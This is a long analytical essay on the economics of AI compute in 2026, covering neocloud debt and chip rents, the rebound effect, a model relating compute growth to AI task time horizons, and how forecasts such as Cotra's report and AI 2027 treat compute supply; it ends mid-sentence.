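In October 2026, investors began to worry about overbuilding. They were most worried about neoclouds, companies that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. CNA's *CoreWeave beats quarterly revenue estimates as AI demand defies growing doubts* reported on 10 November that shares in CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, had fallen more than 40% in a month. CoreWeave had about $50 billion of debt and had never made a profit. Its interest expense in the third quarter was $846 million, more than its net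 loss of $709 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV Stock Climbs 8% After-Hours* (2026).

Lenders now charge such companies far more than they charge the technology giants. Reuters' *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* reports that the extra interest over safe benchmarks on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds rose by 5.57 percentage points in the three months to early December, which took their yield to about 17.5%. The increase was only 0.15 points for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

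High interest rates make new chips more expensive to own. At $38 billion and 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, a data centre costs about $42,000 per H100-equivalent. If the owner borrowed the full amount, the interest would be:

at 7%: $42,000 × 0.07 ÷ 8,760 ≈ $0.34 per hour

at 17.5%: $42,000 × 0.175 ÷ 8,760 ≈ $0.84 per hour

The owner would need about 50 cents more rent per hour to justify the same data centre. CoreWeave has said it will avoid unsecured borrowing at such rates through 2027. It expects to pay 7% to 7.5% on its next loan, which it will secure against the chips.

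The sell-off looks more like a shortage of finance than a glut of chips. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). In October its competitor Nebius said it expected to sell all the capacity due to open in 2027. According to International Business Times' *Nebius Stock Plunges 11% Toward 52-Week Low* (2026), Nebius then cut its 2026 revenue forecast because data centre space it was counting on would open late, and its shares fell 53% in a month. The forecast cut therefore reflects too little capacity rather than too much.

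Demand could still fall short, because a few developers account for much of it. CoreWeave has $132.5 billion in orders, but it will collect the full amount only if its customers can pay. In 2026, Anthropic alone committed about $45 billion to the neocloud Nscale and $35 billion to another, Lambda, according to *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026). Anthropic has also committed up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX through 2029, Sen reports, though Musk says either side can end the agreements. If Anthropic's revenue disappointed, several of its suppliers would lose income at the same time.

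There were also a few signs of spare capacity by late November. SpaceX was seeking a tenant for 50,000 H200s whose lease Anthropic had reportedly declined to renew, though Musk said Anthropic would probably keep renting from SpaceX and might want much more. CafeF reports that new American export restrictions on AI chips and servers had contributed to a surplus in some markets while supply was growing, especially in Asia. Compute can therefore be plentiful in one country while developers in another compete for it.

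### What a crash would do to the price and supply of compute

A financial crash could push rents up or down. If lenders withdrew while customers still wanted chips, companies would install fewer new chips and customers would compete for existing ones. Brett Knoblauch, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, argued that less new construction would make CoreWeave's existing chips more valuable. If customers withdrew instead, owners would cut rents to keep their chips busy. Rents could then fall towards the running cost of about 11 cents per H100-equivalent hour.

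Even in that case, compute could become cheap while its supply grows more slowly. Suppose the world has 60 million H100-equivalents and is on course for 120 million a year later. Demand then weakens, rents fall from $3 to $1 an hour, and companies cancel so many orders that the total reaches only 75 million. A university with a fixed budget can rent three times as many chips as before, but the world has 37.5% fewer chips than it would have had. The largest training run anyone can afford may also be smaller, because investors no longer want to pay for a larger one.

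Lenders had already become more cautious by autumn. Worldwide issuance of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to figures in Parekh's newsletter piece *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (2026). Two months are too few to establish a trend, and the largest cloud companies can still borrow cheaply. They raised $279 billion of the more than $500 billion in AI-related debt that Reuters counted for the year, so bankruptcies among neoclouds would slow construction but not stop it.

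A surplus of chips would also probably end much sooner than the surplus of fibre did. Telecom traffic grew about 41% a year in the period Odlyzko studied. At that rate, traffic that started at 3% of capacity would fill the network in about ten years, or somewhat less if planners kept room for peak hours. If a crash left half of all AI chips idle and demand then resumed growing threefold a year, customers would need all of them again in less than eight months. Old fibre could also carry more data once its owners installed new equipment at each end, but owners of old chips can improve only the software.

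If demand stayed weak, the surplus would last longer. Madrona argues that cheap bandwidth after the telecom bust made companies such as YouTube and Netflix possible. Cheap chips might similarly allow uses of AI that nobody can afford now. The people who built the capacity would bear the losses, as telecom investors did, and might be slow to finance more.

### More work from each chip-hour

Better algorithms and chips can make compute go further within months. If a developer halves the computation needed for each answer, its existing chips can serve twice as many customers. High rents give developers more incentive to make such savings.

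Those savings may not leave chips idle, because people use more of something when it gets cheaper. Economists call this the rebound effect. When the effect is strong enough to increase total use, they call it the Jevons paradox.

Whether efficiency reduces the use of compute depends on how strongly customers respond to price. Suppose each task needs one-kth as much computation as before, its price falls in proportion, and e is the elasticity of demand for tasks. Then:

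change in tasks done = k^e

change in compute used = k^(e − 1)

For a tenfold gain in efficiency:

| Elasticity of demand | Tasks done | Compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | One tenth |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | About one third |
| 1 | 10 times as many | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as much |

Efficiency frees chips when the elasticity is below 1 and increases the demand for them when it is above 1.

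In 2026, tokens of a given quality got cheaper, H100 rents rose, and token use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, climbed sharply from spring, according to a16z figures that Asianet Newsable reports. These events fit the Jevons paradox, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that customers bought more because the models had become good enough for new kinds of work.

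A rough calculation gives an upper limit for the rebound. The MIT researchers found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and Epoch AI found that token use was growing about tenfold. If lower prices had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would have been between 1 and 1.4, and efficiency would have at most doubled compute use. Some of the growth surely came from AI agents, which use more tokens and do work that older models could not. The elasticity was therefore probably lower, perhaps below 1. In that case, efficiency alone would have reduced the need for chips, but demand from new abilities more than offset the reduction.

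The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the rebound is strong, rents could keep rising even if models stop improving and only get cheaper to run. If new abilities are the main cause, a year in which efficiency improved but abilities did not could leave many chips idle.

### Automated production of chips and power

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee in May 2025 that the cost of AI would eventually converge to the cost of energy. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay published the following month, he argued that automating the production of data centres should bring the cost of intelligence down towards the cost of electricity.

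Electricity made up about 5% of the rent of an H100 in April 2026. If electricity were the only cost, the rent would fall by about 95%. Altman's claim was about the cost of intelligence, which could fall further if better algorithms used less electricity for each answer. OpenAI has an interest in the claim because it needs investors to believe that its services will become cheap enough for very wide use.

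The forecaster who says an H100 could rent for $20 an hour accepts much of this argument. He expects compute to become cheap again once robots can turn sand and copper ore into computers, with prices close to those of the raw materials and tools. His forecast covers only the years before then.

Robots would first have to take over many jobs. Machines already carry wafers around modern fabs, so putting robots on the factory floor would save little. Much of the cost is in the equipment, which other companies build from specialised parts. Robots would have to make ASML's machines and the Zeiss mirrors inside them. They would also have to produce ultra-pure chemicals, build cleanrooms and power plants, mine the materials, and make and repair more robots.

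The jobs that remain with people would limit the savings. If automation eliminated 90% of the cost of compute, compute would become ten times cheaper, and no improvement in the automated 90% could reduce the price further. The remaining jobs would also limit speed, since robots that could build everything except EUV machines would still have to wait for ASML to supply them.

Altman's essay, in which he supposes that people have to build the first million humanoid robots by conventional means, has robots then running the supply chain and building more robots, chip factories and data centres. Growth could then be very fast, but it would start from a small base. An automated supply chain that began with 1% of the world's chip production would take 6.6 years to match the original total if its output doubled every year, and about 20 years if it doubled every three years.

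Compute could become scarcer during this period. The AI systems that designed the factories and controlled the robots would also need chips, and companies would want to rent as many chips as possible to finish sooner. Compute would become cheap only after enough of the new factories had opened.

Even full automation might not bring the rent on a chip down to the cost of its electricity. In Restrepo's model, the price of compute settles at the value of what one more unit produces, however little the chip cost to make, and the owner keeps the difference as profit. For the rent to fall to the cost of electricity, people would also have to run out of uses for extra chips that are worth more than the electricity.

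### What the two sides still disagree about

Many predictions of scarcity and abundance are compatible because they concern different dates. Madrona suggests that today's shortage may be over in five years, around 2031, and Altman gave no year for his forecast, so neither contradicts a forecast of $20 an hour in 2028. Other predictions are compatible because they concern different quantities, such as the price of a token and the price of renting a chip.

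They disagree about how long demand will keep growing faster than supply. The capacity due to open in 2027 will provide a test. If neoclouds fill it at 2026 rents or higher, fears of overbuilding were at least premature. If rents fall while data centres open on schedule, demand has probably fallen short. If rents fall because lenders have stopped financing customers as well as builders, the evidence will be harder to interpret.

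A more lasting dispute is over how much more people will use AI as each task gets cheaper. Those who expect scarcity think new uses will keep absorbing efficiency gains, while those who expect abundance think efficiency will eventually grow faster than demand. The record of 2026 cannot settle this, because models became cheaper and more capable at the same time.

Forecasters disagree most about when robots could take over the chip supply chain. Those who expect it in the early 2030s can treat expensive compute as a problem that will last a few years, while those who expect it decades later have to assume that ASML, TSMC and the memory makers will determine how quickly the compute supply grows for most of that time.

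## From compute growth to capability growth

Forecasting AI capability from chip supply requires a rule that converts compute into capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a simple rule in which the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute grows half as fast, so do time horizons.

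Growth rates here are logarithmic, so if something triples every year, halving its growth rate leaves it multiplying by √3, or about 1.73, each year rather than by 1.5. A fall from threefold to 1.7-fold annual growth is therefore almost exactly a halving.

The rule applies only while compute limits AI research more than researchers' labor does. If research done by AI systems could replace much of the compute, progress could speed up even with a fixed supply of chips.

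### Deriving the rule

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that the 50% time horizon of leading AI agents doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. Whitfill and colleagues compared this with the growth of OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025. They took the company's spending from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted dollars into FLOP by guessing which chips OpenAI used, their price and their utilisation. The time horizon and compute both grew at steady, nearly equal rates.

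To explain why one trend should depend on the other, they start with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

speed of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. E is experiment compute, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ measures how much faster algorithms improve when developers run more experiments, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists have long used the same form to model how research drives economic growth.

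Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of the algorithms:

growth of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

Suppose experiment compute grows steadily. If algorithms improve too slowly to keep up, the fraction rises and progress speeds up. If they improve too fast, the fraction falls and progress slows down. The growth of A therefore settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast:

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

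The time horizon depends on both training compute and algorithms:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. If training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, all three grow at the same rate, and the equations combine into:

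growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R&D compute

The terms multiplying the growth of R&D compute combine into a single number, c. If γ had changed as models grew, at least one of the two historical trends should have bent. Neither did, so Whitfill and colleagues conclude that c was constant. Because the two trends have nearly equal slopes, c is about 1. As a rough check, an outside estimate for OpenAI puts λ ÷ β at about 0.95, which gives c = 0.454 × 1.95, or about 0.89.

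Steady growth in two quantities doesn't prove that one causes the other. OpenAI's staff also grew fairly steadily, by a factor of 1.6 a year, and a forecaster could plot time horizons against staff and get an equally straight line. The causal claim comes from the equations, particularly the assumption that experiment compute alone determines how fast algorithms improve.

### A test on Llama and Qwen

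If γ is constant, models that use the same algorithms but differ in training compute should fall on a straight line when compute and time horizon are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Models with different algorithms should fall on parallel lines. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families that each include several sizes of model trained in much the same way.

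They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. For the rest, they inferred time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They then fitted lines to the resulting 30 data points, with one shared slope and a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the starting levels.

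The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicts. One possible reason is that Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, so the larger models had less text per parameter than they could have used. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training error with an ideal balance of text and parameters. This raised the R² to 0.949.

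The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but the data cover only two model families, and the 30 points are not independent because the same models appear under several benchmarks. The test also covers only the link between training compute and time horizons, not the more doubtful half of the argument, that more experiment compute leads to better algorithms.

The same slope suggests that algorithms have improved by a factor of about 3.5 per year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 37, so the data are compatible with algorithms accounting for very different shares of progress.

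### The forecast under OpenAI's 2025 plan

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information had reported in September 2025. The company expected to spend about $350 billion on rented servers by 2030, and The Decoder reported that it planned another $100 billion for reserve capacity. If spending follows these projections and FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, as Whitfill and colleagues assumed, OpenAI's compute will grow at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slow.

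| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | About 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

The delay depends on how far AI still has to go when compute slows:

delay = doublings still needed × (slower doubling time − original doubling time)

A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon needs more doublings to reach a month, and more of those doublings fall in the slow period. Useful automation might require still more doublings, since METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth handing to AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, because errors are harmful or hard to detect. A slowdown in compute would therefore delay dependable AI workers by more than it delays the 50% milestones that forecasters usually quote.

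### Adding researchers and diminishing returns

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which algorithmic progress depends on researchers' labour as well as experiment compute. They weighted labour at 0.67 and experiment compute at 0.33, based on estimates for OpenAI, and held staff growth at 1.6 times a year. Halving compute growth then reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

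Labour makes so little difference because it affects only the algorithms, while training compute still counts in full, and because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute. The result depends somewhat on how fast compute was growing initially. Starting from threefold growth, the same weights give a reduction of about 41%. Both cases assume human staff, whose numbers grow at a human company's hiring rate.

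Diminishing returns make a much bigger difference. In the Llama and Qwen data, the largest models fall short of the trend, which could mean that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the horizon by less than the one before. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the fit improved slightly, to an R² of 0.972, and the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. They treat their main forecast as a lower bound if returns diminish. A slight bend in the data from two model families can therefore change the forecast more than the spending plan does.

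### A slowdown in chip supply

The rest of the arithmetic in this section uses more recent growth rates. Estimates from 2026 put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at about four months, while leading developers' compute grew about threefold a year. Without AI's rising share of wafers, compute growth would fall to 1.68 times a year. The new doubling time would be:

4 months × ln 3 ÷ ln 1.68 ≈ 8.5 months

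An increase from a 16-hour horizon to a 167-hour one, roughly a month of full-time work, requires 3.4 doublings. These take 13.5 months at the faster pace and 28.7 months at the slower one, a delay of about 15 months.

The delay is shorter if compute growth slows later or gradually, as growth in the installed stock of chips does when production slows. Algorithmic progress also takes time to adjust to slower compute growth, because past improvements remain.

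| Growth in compute | Months from 16 to 167 hours | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold throughout | 13.5 | None |
| 1.68-fold from the start | 28.7 | 15 |
| 1.68-fold from the start, with algorithms adjusting gradually | 22.6 | 9 |
| Production slows to 1.68-fold, and the total stock follows | 21.2 | 8 |
| Threefold for a year, then 1.68-fold | 15.3 | 2 |

The row with gradual adjustment sets both λ and β to 1. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this adjustment because it takes only months while compute grows fast, but it takes longer as compute growth slows. If compute stopped growing altogether, time horizons would stop growing too under their rule. But with β at 1, algorithms that had been improving 3.5-fold a year would still improve 2.25-fold in the next year and about 1.6-fold in the year after.

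The last row matters most for forecasts of the next few years. If horizons do double every four months, AI could reach month-long tasks before a slowdown in 2028 has much effect. Whitfill and colleagues found a four-year delay partly because, at the older seven-month pace, most of the doublings came after compute growth slowed. The delay would again be large for longer tasks. Going from 16 hours to 2,000, a year of work, takes seven doublings, and slowing compute growth to 1.68-fold from the start would delay it by about 31 months.

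### A rise in price

Prices affect the forecast through the amount of compute a budget buys. Suppose a developer's budget grows 2.5 times in a year:

if price-performance improves 1.4 times: 2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5 times the compute

if the same computation costs 40% more: 2.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.8 times the compute

If a doubling takes four months when compute grows threefold, it would take 3.5 and 7.6 months with these amounts of compute. If prices rose by 40% a year, the developer would need about 26 months instead of 12 to get from 16 to 167 hours.

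A single price rise causes less delay than repeated rises. If prices go up by 40% in the first year and price-performance then resumes its usual improvement, the developer reaches 167 hours about six months late and stays about six months behind. The delay grows only if prices rise again, so a forecaster who sees prices rise one year should ask whether they will also rise the next.

Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that FLOP per dollar keeps improving did not hold for chip renters in 2026, because newer chips did not fully make up for higher rents. Developers with multi-year contracts will pay the higher rents only when they renew or need more capacity than they reserved. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI was already in this position in 2025, when demand for its products exceeded its forecasts and it had to buy more expensive compute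 at short notice. Its inference costs quadrupled that year.

By late November 2026, some long-term rents were falling. In NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天*, an executive at an inference company said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% within weeks. Eugene Cheah, chief executive of Featherless AI, had signed three- to five-year leases at up to 20% below October's average. If prices were 20% lower, a budget that grew 2.5 times would buy 3.1 times the compute, which would restore the four-month doubling. But these are individual deals, and Ornn's on-demand price for the B200 fell only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.

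### OpenAI's spending plans since 2025

OpenAI now plans to spend far more than the forecast assumed. In February 2026, its target for total compute spending through 2030 was about $600 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Plans $600 Billion Spend on Compute through 2030* (2026). By July, the projection had reached $750 billion, according to Hess's *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (2026). OODA Loop (2026) attributed the increase to new agreements with cloud companies. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reported that an investor presentation from the same month gave a figure of $856 billion.

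Higher total spending does not necessarily make compute grow faster. If OpenAI raised its planned spending by 43% in every year, compute would grow at the same rate as before from a higher starting point. If compute triples each year, it would reach each level about four months earlier. If OpenAI also had to pay 40% more for each unit of compute, higher prices would absorb almost all of the increase from $600 billion to $856 billion.

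How the spending is spread over time matters more. The Decoder reports that early in 2026 OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training that year, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. Briefly's *OpenAI doesn't expect to be profitable until at least 2030* gives $121 billion for research compute in 2028, slightly more in 2029, and less than "$100 million" in 2030. That "million" must be an error for "billion", since the first three years add up to $218 billion and leave about $220 billion for the last two. The table fills in plausible amounts for those two years and compares compute growth with and without better price-performance.

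| Year | Training and research spending | Growth in spending | Compute growth if price-performance improves 1.4 times | Compute growth if it stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $32 billion | | | |
| 2027 | $65 billion | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 2028 | $121 billion | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 2029 | About $125 billion | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 2030 | About $95 billion | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The plan has a sharp slowdown after 2028, as the 2025 plan did. If price-performance stopped improving, OpenAI would have less compute for training and research in 2030 than in 2029.

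OpenAI may not carry out the later years of the plan as written. According to The Decoder, OpenAI expected in early 2025 to use up $11 billion in cash in 2028, then raised that forecast to $47 billion by the autumn and $85 billion by early 2026. A company looking for investors has a reason to show spending levelling off and profits arriving a few years ahead. The slowdown planned for 2029 may similarly disappear from later plans.

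OpenAI could also run short of money. The $856 billion plan assumes that annual revenue will rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that by December the company was on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast. UDN's *周末鬼故事多一則* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was struggling to complete its latest funding round even after cutting the target from $30 billion to $20 billion. The plan's near-term figures therefore look too low and the financing for the rest looks less certain, so the slowdown could come before or after 2028.

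### Why time horizons grew faster after 2024

The shift from a seven-month to a four-month doubling time is hard to explain with the rule. If c is about 1, as it was from 2018 to 2025, compute must grow eightfold a year for horizons to double every four months. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. That is somewhat faster than the longer trend of 3.3-fold a year, but it would have shortened the doubling time only from seven months to about six.

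OpenAI's R&D compute probably grew more slowly than its total compute, because inference took a growing share. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. If training compute stays flat while experiment compute doubles, the equations give about half as much time horizon growth as when both double. Even so, time horizons lengthened faster than before.

Changes in how METR measures time horizons are an unlikely explanation. METR notes, for example, that averaging its human testers' times differently would raise its estimates of task length by about 25%. Every milestone would then come a third of a doubling time earlier, or a little over a month at the current pace, but the doubling time would stay the same.

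A better explanation is that developers changed how they trained models. From late 2024 they put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. If total training compute triples every year while reinforcement learning's share rises from 1% to 50% in two years, compute for reinforcement learning grows 450-fold over that period, or about 21-fold a year. It cannot keep growing that fast once it takes half of all training compute, because taking the other half would only double its share.

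If that explains the acceleration, it is a one-time gain. Each year at the four-month pace puts horizons about nine months ahead of the old trend, and they keep that lead when the old pace returns. But the faster pace could continue if developers have found a lasting way to get more from each unit of compute, or if AI systems have started to speed up the research. In that case, the rule's c would have risen from about 1 to 1.9. The table shows how long horizons would take to grow from 16 to 167 hours in each case.

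| | Compute grows threefold | Compute grows 1.68-fold |
|---|---|---|
| The faster pace lasts (c ≈ 1.9) | 13.5 months | 29 months |
| The old relationship returns (c ≈ 1) | 26 months | 54 months |

Losing the recent acceleration would cause about as long a delay as the slowdown in chip supply. A forecaster who knew exactly how many chips developers would have could still be wrong by two years about when AI will do month-long tasks. The record so far is a reason for caution about long forecasts in both directions. A METR staff member wrote in Planned Obsolescence that software engineering forecasts made in January 2026 soon felt much too conservative.

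### Two causes of a price rise

Compute can become more expensive because AI models have become more useful, in which case the price rise accompanies faster progress, or because suppliers have failed to deliver, in which case it accompanies slower progress.

Suppose developers bought 100 units of compute last year at $2 each, and suppliers were on course to sell 300 this year at the same price. If better models make buyers want far more compute, the price might double and suppliers might manage to produce 320 units. If instead an accident closes some chip factories and only 150 units reach buyers, the price might also double.

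| | Better models | Factory failure |
|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | $4 | $4 |
| Units sold | 320 | 150 |
| Total spending | $1,280 | $600 |
| Growth in compute | 3.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Horizon doubling time | 3.8 months | 10.8 months |

Total spending was $200 the year before, so it at least triples in both cases. A forecaster who saw only prices and spending could mistake the factory failure for a boom. Either the number of chips delivered or developers' revenue per chip would distinguish the two.

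Better models seem to have caused most of the rise in compute rents in 2026. The supply of compute kept growing fast despite the shortages of wafers and memory, and developers were earning more from each unit of compute. The rise is therefore poor evidence for longer timelines.

The price rise can slow research even when better models cause it, because a developer that earns more from each chip has a reason to move chips from experiments to serving customers. In the example, if R&D's share of compute falls from 60% to 40%, compute for R&D grows only 2.1 times and the horizon takes 5.8 months to double instead of 3.8. Patel expects the leading developers to shift compute toward R&D instead. Smaller developers and universities lose compute either way, because their budgets do not rise with the value of the best models.

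Falling prices are similarly ambiguous. They accompany faster progress if suppliers are delivering more, but not if weak demand has led investors to cut developers' budgets. There was some evidence of weak demand in late 2026. NOWnews reports that 59% of attendees at one event for trading chip contracts were sellers and only 23% were buyers. UDN cites a TechCrunch report that spending on AI had stalled, partly because customers were not using enough additional tokens to offset lower prices. But the same report described chip rents as relatively stable and suggested that some companies had simply reserved more chips than they needed while others still wanted them.

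In Dwarkesh's scenario, an H100 could rent for $20 an hour in 2028, but only because AI has already automated software engineering by then. A forecaster who accepts this scenario should not use the high price as a reason to push back the date of that automation, though the price could delay progress after it.

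## What published timelines assume about compute

Most published AI timelines set the growth of compute supply in advance and assume that better models won't change it. This leaves out how more useful AI raises both the price of compute and the money available to buy it. Of the main forecasts, only two tie the supply of compute to AI's commercial success: Epoch AI's economic model GATE, and Vladimir Nesov's argument that compute growth will slow sharply around 2029.

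The forecasts also cover different events, from AI that can do all of a company's coding to AI that transforms the world economy. Some of the gap between their dates comes from this difference.

### Cotra's three curves

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report estimates when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the compute needed for training from several comparisons with the human brain and other biology, and the results differ by many orders of magnitude. She projected the compute a developer could afford using three curves that grow exponentially and then level off. *Transformative AI and Compute* gives the report's main settings.

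| Curve | Early growth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | A million times the 2020 level, by 2100 |
| Spending on the final training run | Starts from about $1 million | 1% of the largest country's GDP for up to five years |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubles every 2 to 3 years | 10 to 100,000 times the 2020 level |

Cotra thought computation per dollar could improve about 144-fold in 20 years. Better transistors would contribute a factor of 3 and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 8 would come from cheaper production, because chipmakers that changed designs less often could spread the cost of each design over more sales. Compute would then keep getting cheaper even if chips stopped getting much faster. She thought this price forecast was probably the least informed part of her model.

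The three curves in this model do not affect one another, so a chip shortage cannot raise the price and a profitable AI system cannot raise spending.

Once spending reaches its ceiling, it grows only as fast as the economy, about 3% a year. If algorithms also double in efficiency every 2.5 years, effective compute then grows:

1.03 × 1.32 × 1.32 ≈ 1.8 times a year

A tenfold increase takes about four years at that rate. If computation per dollar doubled only every five years, the increase would take about 15 months longer. Underestimating the compute requirement by a factor of ten would make the forecast about four years too early, so the date depends more on the comparison with the brain than on the price of chips.

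Hardware stayed close to Cotra's forecast until 2025, but spending grew and algorithms improved much faster than she expected. GPT-4.5's final training run cost at least a hundred times as much as the most expensive run published when she wrote. Whitfill and colleagues' central estimate is that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, while Cotra assumed 1.3- to 1.4-fold.

Cotra's original median was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Tom Davidson's later model kept her method of estimating the compute requirement but let AI speed up software and hardware research. With his original settings, the model gave 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with the newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

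### AI 2027's compute forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of the year. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that its timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. The accompanying compute forecast estimated what hardware such a timeline would involve.

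Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. More efficient chips would contribute 1.35-fold a year and higher chip production 1.65-fold. The leading company, for which Dean used OpenAI as an example, would also increase its share about 1.5-fold a year, so its own compute would grow 3.4-fold a year.

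| | Dean's forecast | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | About 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | 38–47 million |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.7 million |
| OpenAI's compute, end of 2026 | 5.3 million | About 5.4 million |
| Leading company's compute cost, 2026 | $40 billion | Nearly $10 billion in one quarter (Anthropic) |
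| Leading company's revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | $36 billion planned (OpenAI); Anthropic heading for a rate of $100–150 billion a year by December |
| Share of compute serving customers, 2025 | 30% | 40–50% (OpenAI) |

The 2026 estimates of compute are rough because they convert Patel's figures for power capacity into chips at the number of chips per gigawatt in OpenAI's 2025 fleet, and newer chips do more computation per gigawatt. Even so, Dean's forecast of the quantity of compute looks accurate.

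Dean was less accurate about price. He expected the cost of an H100-equivalent, excluding buildings and cooling, to fall from $25,000 in 2025 to $20,000 in 2026 and $15,000 in 2027. But in 2026 memory prices rose severalfold, and renters who switched to newer chips got little or no extra computation per dollar. He did expect competition for chips to slow the improvement in computation per dollar, but only in 2027, and only from about 1.4-fold to 1.2-fold.

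Wafers also ran short sooner than Dean expected. He thought packaging and memory would limit production through 2027, with AI chips using at most about 40% of TSMC's capacity at 5 and 3 nanometres. He expected wafers to become the limit after that, slowing growth in chip production to 1.25-fold a year. Multiplied by his 1.35-fold gain from better chips, that gives 1.69-fold growth in compute, almost the same as the 1.68 in Dwarkesh's breakdown.

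Dean expected the leading company to move compute from customers to research as AI took over more of the work. Experiments would take 35% of its compute by late 2027, up from 4% in 2024, while the share serving customers would fall from 33% to 13%. Running the AI researchers would take only 6%, because running more of them would leave too little compute for their experiments. He called this part of the forecast a best guess, and through 2025 customers took a larger share than he had projected.

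AI progress has little effect on hardware in Dean's forecast. Automated chip design raises the average performance of chips made in 2027 from 2.2 times that of an H100 to 2.4 times. Most of the scenario's speed comes from software. Between March and December 2027, the main model's training compute only doubles, from 2 × 10²⁸ to 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, while AI goes from matching the best human programmers to superintelligence. In those months, AI systems multiply the pace of research by 4 at first and eventually by 2,000. A forecaster who accepted every chip figure but rejected those multipliers could arrive at a much later date.

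In a mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Since compute was roughly on schedule, a shortage of chips is unlikely to explain the lag. The project attributes part of the lag to the scenario's writers having overestimated how much AI was speeding up research at the start of the scenario.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced its timeline model in December 2025. The new model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI system that can do all of a leading AI company's coding. In the model, the company uses compute to train AI systems, to run experiments and to run the AI systems that write code. Adding coders helps less and less as the company runs short of compute for experiments.

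*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Thomas Kwa, METR, 2026) assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. Annual growth then falls steadily from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058, which approximates the AI Futures series after 2030. The model takes compute growth as an input, so higher revenue or better AI does not increase it.

With median settings, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. The new one gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year delay roughly as follows:

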